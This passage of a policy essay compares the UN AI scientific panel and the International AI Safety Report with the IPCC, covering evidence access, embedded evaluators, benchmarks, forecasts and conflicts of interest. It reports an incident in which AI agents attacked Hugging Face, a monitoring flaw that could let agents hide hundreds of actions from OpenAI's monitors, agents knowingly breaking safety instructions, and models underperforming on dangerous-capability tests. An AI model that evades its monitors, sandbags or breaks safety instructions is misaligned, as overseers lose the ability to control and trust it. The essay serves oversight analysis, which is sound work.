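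The press release concedes that the immediate lesson is mundane: people at OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It calls misaligned goals the graver concern and warns that safeguards designed today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. It concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a striking claim to base largely on one incident. Common Dreams used the word "unravelling" in its headline.

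The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and using several layers of protection, as options for governments to consider. It makes no recommendations, but it does observe that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough of them to notice every pattern, which supports having an international panel.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for documents released before editing is finished. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that it will post updated versions at the same address and list earlier ones below, so readers can see what changes. On the day the brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with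 it, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

Publishing before wide review gave governments the panel's analysis about two months after the incident became public, while they were still deciding how to respond. It was also risky, because an error would have spread just as quickly. An early mistake on the scale of the IPCC's glacier date could do lasting damage to a new panel with no track record.

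### How the two bodies divide the work

On paper, the Safety Report covers emerging risks at the frontier of AI, while the UN panel covers those risks and everything else about AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel, dropping subjects from the first edition such as bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment.

The two bodies' subjects already overlap. The Safety Report kept its chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which the UN panel also covers. The UN panel chose loss of control, one of the Safety Report's core subjects, for its first brief. That choice was understandable because the Hugging Face incident was the year's most important event for people who study AI risk. But neither body has published an agreement on how to divide the work, and if both issue short papers on the same incidents, one body's papers will probably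 be redundant.

The two bodies share people and ideas as well as a subject. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel's preliminary report also uses the Safety Report's idea of an "evidence dilemma" and cites the Safety Report as a source.

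This overlap makes contradictions less likely, which should ease Bommasani's worry about parallel panels. It also means that agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation. If Bengio and the researchers around him are wrong about how likely AI agents are to escape control, both bodies could make the same mistake. The Safety Report's other 33 writers and the UN panel's other 39 members offer some protection if they are willing to contradict one of the most cited scientists alive.

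Bengio is open about his political views too. LawZero, the non-profit where he is scientific director, signed the Paris Call in November 2026. When Transformer asked him about international agreements, he said, speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair, that he thought such an agreement was in countries' rational interest. The distinction is proper, but a government that opposes such agreements may ignore it.

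Although the two bodies have many people in common, they don't always measure the same thing. The Safety Report counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in February, and the UN panel counted more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI in July. Some of the difference is probably growth, but some may come from the definitions, and nobody can tell how much without checking the underlying figures.

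The table compares both bodies with the IPCC. Its figures for IPCC authors, comments and length refer to the 2021 volume on physical science.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies founded it in 1988 | The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and mitigation | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
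| Authors | 234, including 36 review editors | 34 writers, including the chair | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Role of governments | Agree on outline, budget and schedule; approve the Summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appoint the members and may set tasks; do not approve the text |
| Outside review | 78,007 comments, published with replies | Specialists, senior advisers, 18 companies and civil society groups; comments not printed in the report | Wider consultation still to come after the July 2026 report |
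| Uncertainty | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | Mostly ordinary words, with some scenarios and forecasts | Mostly ordinary words, with a list of evidence gaps |
| Length | About 2,500 pages | 220 pages | About 60 pages |
| Frequency | Every six or seven years, plus special reports | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them | Every year, plus thematic briefs |
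| Next report | Timetable not agreed | No public date | For the Global Dialogue in May 2027 |

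## Can AI evidence be assessed the way climate evidence is?

Like the IPCC, both AI panels review other people's research, so their reports can be no better than that research allows. The first three premises of the case for an "IPCC for AI" are that outside experts can see the evidence, that findings stay true long enough to be useful, and that researchers measure things in comparable ways. Climate science does fairly well on all three, while AI research does worse on each, though some of the gaps are easier to narrow than others.

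### Who can see the evidence

Outside researchers can check much of the evidence on climate change. Weather services and space agencies publish most of their temperature records, and anyone can download results from the main climate models. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubts about the temperature records, assembled a team to recalculate them, and it found much the same warming. A company can keep its own climate research private, as Exxon did with some accurate projections from the late 1970s onwards, but it can't stop a university from studying the climate.

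AI companies own the systems that scientists want to study. Private firms produced 91 per cent of 2025's notable AI models, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, plus some disclosures required by law. Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

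The International AI Safety Report offers a rough measure of how far an assessment depends on companies. In its reference list, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any work that a for-profit AI company published or that such a company's staff mostly wrote. The report cites 111 works up to the end of its first section, which explains what general-purpose AI is and how developers build it. Of these, 45 (41 per cent) have an asterisk. The share is 63 per cent among the first 52 works, many of which are companies' own descriptions of their models, and 20 per cent among the other 59.

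The true share is a little higher, because at least four works without an asterisk also came mostly from Google researchers. These include the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer and the paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Counting all four raises the share to 44 per cent. But a section that describes the models probably cites company research more than a section about jobs would.

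A company document may be accurate, and companies have little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but assessors can't tell what the company left out. Using only peer-reviewed work doesn't solve this, because it excludes much of the newest evidence. The first version of the Safety Report, an interim edition from 2024, relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential data.

### What outsiders can see and publish

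The best reply is that outsiders can now test some models before they go on sale. British and American government institutes have done so since 2024, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Late that year they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

But testing only the finished model misses a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by asking the model questions.

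Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had let in METR, a testing organisation, by 16 October. The terms below for Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those for OpenAI come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* and describe a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, ran in July and August, before the promise.

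| Who | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models and test data that developers agree to share | Reports on some of the models they test |
| SecureBio and other narrow reviewers at Anthropic | What they need for one narrow review | Only what Anthropic permits |
| Middle-tier evaluators at Anthropic | More information than narrow reviewers get | Their results, without Anthropic's approval |
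| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Its own assessments; Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of detail, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR and Redwood in the OpenAI pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, after OpenAI's redactions |

METR can say publicly that Anthropic asked for a removal, and whether it thinks the request was justified. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. OpenAI received a 61-page report while everyone else got the summary, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed a line of code or an important finding. A panel citing both evaluations should trust the Anthropic one more, even if the evaluators were equally careful at both companies.

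Access still helped the evaluators in the pilot find a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. An ordinary test of the model would probably have missed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. At Anthropic, the doubts are about independence. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going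 rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do significant other business with. This rule seems right, and it would disqualify Accenture.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the supervisors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Unlike METR, those supervisors can demand documents by law and can't be removed by the company they examine. But METR may be able to publish more than they can, since bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential. That would help a panel that reviews published evidence.

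Several proposals would make it easier for companies to share what they know. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators check specific safety claims by developers and report publicly whether they hold up. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general structure of a danger and only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. They also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it. NASA runs such a system for aviation, accepting safety reports that airlines might hesitate to give their regulator.

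A panel writing in 2027 should therefore have better evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI than earlier panels had, if both companies keep the arrangements going, but it will know much less about any developer that gives outsiders no access.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Findings about the climate usually last. The likely range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1979, and when the IPCC later narrowed it, the new range lay inside the old one. A government that read the 2013 report six years late was not badly misled, because the physics had not changed.

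AI systems change much faster than the climate does. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks these systems can complete. If that pace continues, task length will grow over a report's cycle by a factor of 2 raised to the cycle's length divided by the doubling time.

| Type of report | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
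|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment, as at the IPCC | 6 years | 10 to 18 | About 1,250 to 260,000 times |
| Annual report | 1 year | About 2 to 3 | About 3 to 8 times |
| Short brief | 10 weeks | Less than 1 | About 1.3 to 1.5 times |

Suppose the best system at the start of a six-year cycle can complete tasks that take a person one hour. By the end of the cycle, it could complete tasks that take a person about 31 weeks of full-time work at the slower rate, or about 130 years at the faster rate. Researchers can't time a programmer on a 130-year task, so either the trend or the measure will surely break down long before then. But even at the slower rate, the report would describe systems that few people still used.

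The evidence in an annual report is also older than the report itself. If the authors stop collecting evidence three months before publication, their newest evidence will be 15 months old when the next edition comes out, which is enough time for between two and nearly four doublings.

The measure behind these calculations, METR's time horizon, has serious limits. METR times skilled people on software engineering and research tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before an AI system's success rate falls to 50 per cent. A system that fails half the time may be a useful assistant, but few people would trust it with work where failure is dangerous, such as running a power station. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and a definite right answer, unlike much of what people do at work.

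The doubling time, given as four to seven months, also depends on which years are counted. The UN panel's report charts one doubling every 6.6 months over the longer period and every 4.6 months since October 2024. Over six years, those two rates give task lengths that differ by a factor of about 27. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the best models have already reached that level.

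People often leave out some of these limits when they repeat the figure. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling, which is a much broader claim than the panel made about certain software tasks. A long task may be tedious rather than complex. Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete also doesn't double the danger, since an attacker still needs a motive, a target and a way past the target's defences.

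Findings also go out of date at different speeds. If a report establishes that AI can do something, later systems can usually do it too, so the finding remains true but becomes incomplete. The UN panel describes some older results on AI research as "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. Findings about what AI can't do go out of date much faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by September a model had solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. People can disagree about how much insight those problems needed, but by then it would have been risky for a minister to rely on the February list.

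Other findings could last for years. The shortage of public information about how companies train their models has persisted across many models, and there is still no reliable way to ensure that an AI agent will follow its instructions. Evidence on jobs and education takes years to accumulate, regardless of what the latest model can do. A slow report could cover these subjects well, but it would be a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

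### What faster reports give up

The IPCC's two main rounds of outside review normally take at least 16 weeks, longer than the brief's entire ten-week timeline. Even a single eight-week round would leave only two weeks to write the brief and respond to comments. A panel in a hurry must therefore consult fewer people or invite comments only after publishing, as the UN panel did with its brief on the Hugging Face attack.

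A short review gives reviewers fewer chances to notice a mistake, though long reviews miss some too, as the IPCC's glacier error showed. It may also exclude people in small ministries or universities who can't read a draft at short notice. Other researchers have less time to repeat a surprising experiment, so a panel that cites a result a month after publication may discover a year later that nobody else could reproduce it.

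This is a bigger loss in AI than in climate science, because AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. Pouget and colleagues warn that assessors would have to vet such sources rigorously themselves. If a panel doesn't have time to do that, a mistaken claim on a company's website could reach a minister without any independent expert having checked it.

One remedy is to update a report when the evidence changes rather than on a fixed date. Most participants in the workshop on risk modelling preferred this. They suggested that a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or an important test result could each prompt a revision. On a fixed schedule, authors may wait months to correct something important and then spend time revising chapters that are still accurate.

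To keep its findings up to date, an assessment panel would have to record the assumptions behind each one as well as the evidence. Suppose the panel judges that few criminals could attack a water company because the attack requires an expert programmer. If a test later shows that an AI system can do the programming, the panel would know to revise that judgement and could leave the rest of the report alone. Readers could also see which findings were in doubt before the revision appeared.

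Continuous updating would preserve more careful review than rewriting everything each year, but somebody would have to watch constantly for changes. The workshop's participants worried that risk modelling and AI testing already lacked the resources to keep up. The Safety Report's writers and the UN panel's members have other jobs, so continuous updating would probably require a larger permanent staff.

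### Temperatures and test scores

Climate scientists share units of measurement and, more importantly, a physical theory. Because energy is conserved, the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases must warm the sea, land or air, melt ice, or escape to space. Scientists can therefore check satellite measurements against thermometers in the ocean. The same theory let the IPCC combine very different kinds of evidence when it estimated climate sensitivity.

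AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that become less useful as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers made especially hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. When several models score close to 100 per cent, the test no longer shows which is most capable, and researchers have to build a harder one whose scores they can't compare directly with the old ones.

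High scores can also mislead, because a model may have memorised answers that appeared in its training data. Researchers increasingly keep their questions secret to prevent this, but secrecy makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Models that recognise a test for dangerous abilities may also perform worse on it than they could. Climate scientists have many problems with their instruments too, but measuring a glacier does not change how fast it melts.

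Researchers have tried to build a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 40 benchmarks, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. Its top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The index is useful for tracking the pace of progress. But unlike a degree of warming, a point on the index has no theory connecting it to anything outside the tests, so nobody can calculate, for example, how many more cyberattacks to expect if the index rises by 10 points.

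*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a basic limit of benchmarks, which can indicate that a model has an ability but not how often people will misuse it or how much harm will result. Company safety policies have a similar weakness when they promise action if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Without a numerical threshold or an agreed experiment, two companies could see the same results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. Even when developers report the same property, such as chain-of-thought monitorability, they test it differently, so the results are hard to compare.

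A panel could use the IPCC's confidence scale and also press researchers to agree on tests for particular dangers. Neither step would give AI research the theory it lacks, but climate scientists needed decades to build up their evidence too, and AI researchers have only recently begun to test for these dangers.

### Forecasts two decades apart

Experts disagree about the future of AI even more than about its present. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publish much earlier dates. They expect an "automated coder" around the end of this decade, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*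 they estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI would have to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and psychotherapy, while an automated coder would only have to take over the programming at a leading AI company. Both forecasts could therefore be right, because AI could automate most programming by 2030 and still take another 20 years to meet the institute's definition of AGI.

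The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both median views would see only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80 per cent, so her overall median date would be later than 2050.

The two groups' dates differ partly because of their definitions and partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving and whether that pace will last. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to give the later dates less weight, but it does not show that the AI Futures Project is right. Good benchmark results are weaker evidence about jobs that no benchmark measures well.

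A panel that averaged these forecasts would get a date around 2040 that neither group believes and that doesn't refer to any defined kind of AI system. It would do better to publish both definitions and explain what evidence would distinguish the two forecasts. For example, if systems took over nearly all the programming at an AI company but remained poor at most other office work, the AI Futures Project would be right about its milestone, and the institute's experts would still have a good case for theirs.

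### Making disagreement useful

The IPCC faces a similar problem with future emissions, which depend on politics as well as physics. It reports how much warming to expect under each of several emissions paths rather than choosing one forecast. An AI panel could likewise ask what governments would need if task length kept doubling every four months, and what they would need if progress slowed sharply. Some measures, such as better protection for hospitals' computers, would be worthwhile in both cases, so governments could pay for them without first settling the argument about AGI.

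The workshop's 22 experts wanted to go further and model how AI could cause particular harms, chiefly through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two methods. In the first, analysts break a scenario into steps, estimate the chance of success at each, and multiply those chances together. As an invented example, suppose criminals try to attack hospitals 1,000 times a year. They get in 10 per cent of the time, avoid detection in 20 per cent of those break-ins, and extract a ransom in half of the undetected ones. That makes 10 successful attacks a year. If each costs $5 million, the yearly damage is $50 million. If AI doubles the criminals' chance of getting in, the damage rises to $100 million.

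The calculation gets harder when AI affects several steps at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI doubles attackers' success rate at getting in, and a 50 per cent chance that it doubles their success rate at avoiding detection. If the two are independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that both happen and the damage reaches $200 million. But an AI model that writes good attack software is probably also good at hiding it. If the two abilities always came together, the chance would be 50 per cent. Most current risk models assume independence, mainly because working out how each pair of uncertain quantities is related is so laborious. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

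The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how some factors affect the probability of others. Analysts can include defences as well as attacks and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. The network is mainly meant to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act, for instance by pausing a release. However, a standard network has trouble representing feedback loops, such as when defenders respond to an attack and the attackers change their methods.

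The workshop's participants largely agreed that AI, like climate science, needs several models rather than a single winner. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, a panel can be more confident in those answers. If the answers differ widely, the panel can look for the assumption responsible and tell researchers to study it. Models may also support the same action while giving different estimates of the danger. For example, one might put the yearly damage from attacks on hospitals at $50 million and another at $2 billion. If both show that updating old software prevents more harm than training staff, a health minister could act on that result despite the gap between the estimates.

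The comparison with climate science is weaker for deciding which models to trust. The paper mentions a weather forecasting technique that gives more weight to models with a better record. Forecasters can check that record every day, but, as the paper acknowledges, models of AI catastrophes can't be validated this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Agreement between models will also be weaker evidence if they all rely on the same few benchmarks and experts.

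Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. They might give one group of novice hackers an AI system and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a step of an attack. If the model predicted that AI would triple the success rate and the two groups' rates barely differ, the model needs correcting. Some researchers want to replace scarce human experts with AI systems that imitate them. That would be cheaper, but people would have to check the answers carefully because AI systems would be used to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

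Even a well-tested risk model covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so it probably underestimates the total danger, as the workshop's participants pointed out. A panel could still use it to compare two safeguards, since the comparison may be right even if the total is far off. But it would be a poor basis for telling a government that a new AI system is safe to release.

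## Would governments and companies accept the findings?

A panel with excellent evidence and sensible risk models could still fail because nobody trusts or uses its report. The last three premises of the case for an "IPCC for AI" are that parties with a stake in the result do not control it, that the governments that matter accept it, and that acceptance changes decisions. The 2026 reports were an early test of all three.

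### Oil companies and AI companies

Climate scientists have also worked under scrutiny from a rich industry. In the 1990s, oil, coal and car companies funded a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, which sent people to IPCC meetings and publicly disputed the findings. In 1996 it accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" after the scientists writing one chapter revised it late in the process. The scientists said they were responding to review comments.

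The IPCC still allowed oil company employees to be authors. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which led many countries to aim for net zero emissions by 2050. Whatever he contributed, the report's conclusions were unlikely to please an oil company.

The IPCC could probably have managed without him, though, because universities and public agencies do most climate research. Oil companies don't own the atmosphere, but AI companies own the systems that a panel wants to assess, and they employ many of the people who know how to build them. They also pay for much of the research that a panel reads. Oweke argues that this money skews the field towards commercial uses and away from the effects on society. Even a panel made up entirely of professors would therefore read research that companies had helped to shape.

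It is also harder to predict how an AI company's interests will bias a finding. Oil companies had an obvious reason to play down warming, but an AI developer may want a panel to play down a danger that could bring new rules, or to stress the danger if those rules would mainly hurt smaller rivals.

### Four seats out of forty

Four of the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members hold their primary positions at large US technology firms, according to Oweke. His count leaves out past positions and ties to companies outside the US. For example, Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes. Alibaba makes Qwen, one of the open models that the panel discussed in its first report.

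The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, which had made it clear that an interest counts even if it only looks like a conflict.

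The Assembly also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It did not limit how many members could come from one industry, so two employees from each of 20 technology companies could in theory fill every seat.

The larger gap concerns what happens after a member discloses an interest. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures or specify who decides whether an interest is serious or when a member should step aside. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents disclosure as a safeguard of impartiality but doesn't provide those details. The panel's first report contained no declarations, as Tucker and colleagues noted, so readers can't tell whether someone who works for a company helped write the passage about its products.

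The IPCC's member governments set such rules themselves. Oweke explains that governments settled for a vague resolution on the UN panel because they could not agree on anything more detailed.

Donors are another source of suspicion. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A donor's investments are a weaker influence than a salary, but the disclosure rule covers members and not donors. The Assembly did want donations made public.

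The panel needs donors because governments gave it no new money. They told Secretary-General António Guterres to support it "within existing resources". When a journalist reminded him in February 2026 that the UN was talking of running out of money by July, he replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for something of such wide interest, according to the UN transcript.

### Should company employees write the reports?

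The first argument for excluding them is financial. Technology companies often pay senior staff partly in shares. If a panel member owns $2 million of her employer's shares and an unwelcome finding would lower the price by 5 per cent, agreeing to it would cost her $100,000. Even if she is honest, she might find the evidence a little less convincing than her colleagues do. She may also worry about her job, since, as Oweke points out, some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

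Disclosure alone doesn't solve this, because a minister who reads that models rarely help beginners make weapons can't tell who argued for the word "rarely".

The argument for including developers' employees is that a panel without them could be badly informed. Someone who has filtered dangerous material out of training data knows what the filters tend to miss, while an outsider may only have read that the filtering was done. Frontier models are also so expensive to train that very few academics have any experience of it. But an employee may have signed a contract that forbids her to share the most relevant facts she knows, so she can offer the panel mostly judgement rather than inside information.

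Four of the 40 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are company employees, but the panel's record so far suggests that this does not prevent criticism. In September it blamed the Hugging Face incident on neglected security and warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions. The finding about the incident is weak evidence, because an employee of one of OpenAI's competitors loses little when OpenAI looks bad. The warning about training methods is a better test, because rival developers train their agents in broadly similar ways.

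Companies could also benefit from how a panel defines AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and argued that the UN panel's definition obscures the role of designers and developers more than earlier ones did. He fears that governments will do the same in their policies. He attributes the panel's wording to an attempt at neutrality rather than to company pressure. He also quotes the panel's finding that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, so the report does not consistently defend the companies.

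The International AI Safety Report has a sensible answer to the dilemma. None of its writers works at an AI developer, but companies can comment on drafts. The UN panel is allowed to consult outside experts informally, so it could hear from company staff without giving them a say over the text. But its current members serve until 2029, so in the meantime it could ask those with company jobs to sit out discussions of their employers and direct competitors. It could also publish its members' declarations at almost no cost.

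Clear separation would also help readers distinguish the scientific panel from bodies that represent companies. In July Common Dreams reported that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was convening an AI for Good Global Commission full of technology executives, including the heads of Salesforce and Amazon. There is nothing wrong with companies openly speaking for themselves on such a commission, but the same agency supplies staff to the scientific panel's secretariat, so a reader could easily mistake one body for the other.

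### Independence or ownership

The fifth premise is in tension with the fourth. Governments find it hard to disown an IPCC summary they have approved. The UN panel's text doesn't need their approval, so they can't edit it, but they can easily ignore it.

Countries argued about government influence over the panel when they negotiated the resolution. Oweke, who represented the developing countries, recounts that they wanted governments to have at least a tenuous link to the panel so that they could guide its administration and governance. They also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

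Both positions make sense. A country with few AI researchers may fear that a panel of independent scientists will study the concerns of the countries where most of them work. A richer country may fear that a government with something to hide will use any link to the panel to get an awkward passage removed. The richer countries got most of what they wanted, but the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations when he drew up his list.

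Governments agreed much more easily that technology companies should have no undue influence. They were also wary of the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. According to Oweke, they did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to involve several agencies. But that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies.

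The panel can give governments some sense of ownership. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it presents its annual report to governments in person, but attending these briefings doesn't commit a government to anything.

### The vote of 117 to 2

The UN General Assembly record shows that the Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. A government can let a resolution pass this way even if it dislikes the text. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom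 Russia had nominated.

The result shows broad support, though a little less than the ratio suggests, because 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, so their absence was not necessarily a protest.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). She told the UN to concentrate on work such as peace and humanitarian aid, and objected to attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Inquirer Plus adds that she would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that she called the selection "nontransparent".

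The panel can't make rules for anyone, so the complaint about regulation doesn't apply to it. The complaint is stronger when applied to what might follow. The same resolution requires diplomats to hold talks in 2027 to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, and an American official who opposes any UN role could reasonably see the panel as the first step toward regulation.

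The worry about authoritarian influence is weaker. China and the United States each have two of the 40 members, the most the rules allow, and Russia has one. No government approves the text. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Euronews is mistaken to call the two US members representatives of their country. Lovelace's criticism of the selection was reasonable, because UN bodies had narrowed the field to 40 names before the Assembly voted.

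The United States seems to have distanced itself from the 2026 International AI Safety Report as well. It nominated no adviser and does not appear to have published a reason. The leading American developers did comment on drafts, which may have improved the report but doesn't oblige them or their government to accept its conclusions.

China's support has not yet been tested much. It voted for the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The Fudan University commentary praises the preliminary report for its attention to developing countries and its mention of Chinese open models, though Fudan's scholars do not speak for the government. Beijing could still reject a finding that embarrassed a Chinese developer, even if it welcomed one that AI is too concentrated in American hands.

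### What an assessment is worth without Washington

The American absence matters because the United States has powers over the leading developers that nobody else has. In June 2026, experts and policymakers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that one adviser there said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The article also notes that the United States had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before.

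Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, is more hopeful. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argues that shared scientific foundations make durable action possible. Her main example is the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded by governments in 1944, which helped make flying safe by replacing a patchwork of national rules.

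The Soviet Union did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization until 1970, so an international system can work for decades without one of the great powers. But the United States, which built most of the world's airliners, hosted the founding conference. It is also home to many of the leading AI developers, so its absence from an AI system would be a more serious gap than the Soviet absence was in aviation.

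Other countries can still make good use of an assessment. Many of the dangers reach them wherever the model was trained, and they can prepare for those without US permission. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A health minister in a low-income country who reads that AI is making cyberattacks easier could fund another team.

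Governments can also set conditions as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to make the power to switch off an AI product in an emergency a condition of buying it. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse and lose few sales. Refusing a large group of countries would be harder. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in its signatories' markets, and he said 18 heads of state and government supported it, according to dpa-AFX. A separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models has the support of 32 states and the European Commission.

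Those countries could use an assessment to decide which conditions to set. The speakers in Ottawa hoped for this kind of coalition, and one claimed that staff at several frontier developers wanted it too because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. The claim is anonymous and second-hand. American states may be another audience. California already has a law on how frontier developers manage risk, and it need not wait for the federal government to endorse a panel's findings.

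None of this lets outsiders control what a company does before it sells a product. A customer's conditions could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. So an assessment that Washington ignores can help other countries defend themselves and bargain over products, but it can do much less about accidents inside the laboratories.

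### What followed in Geneva

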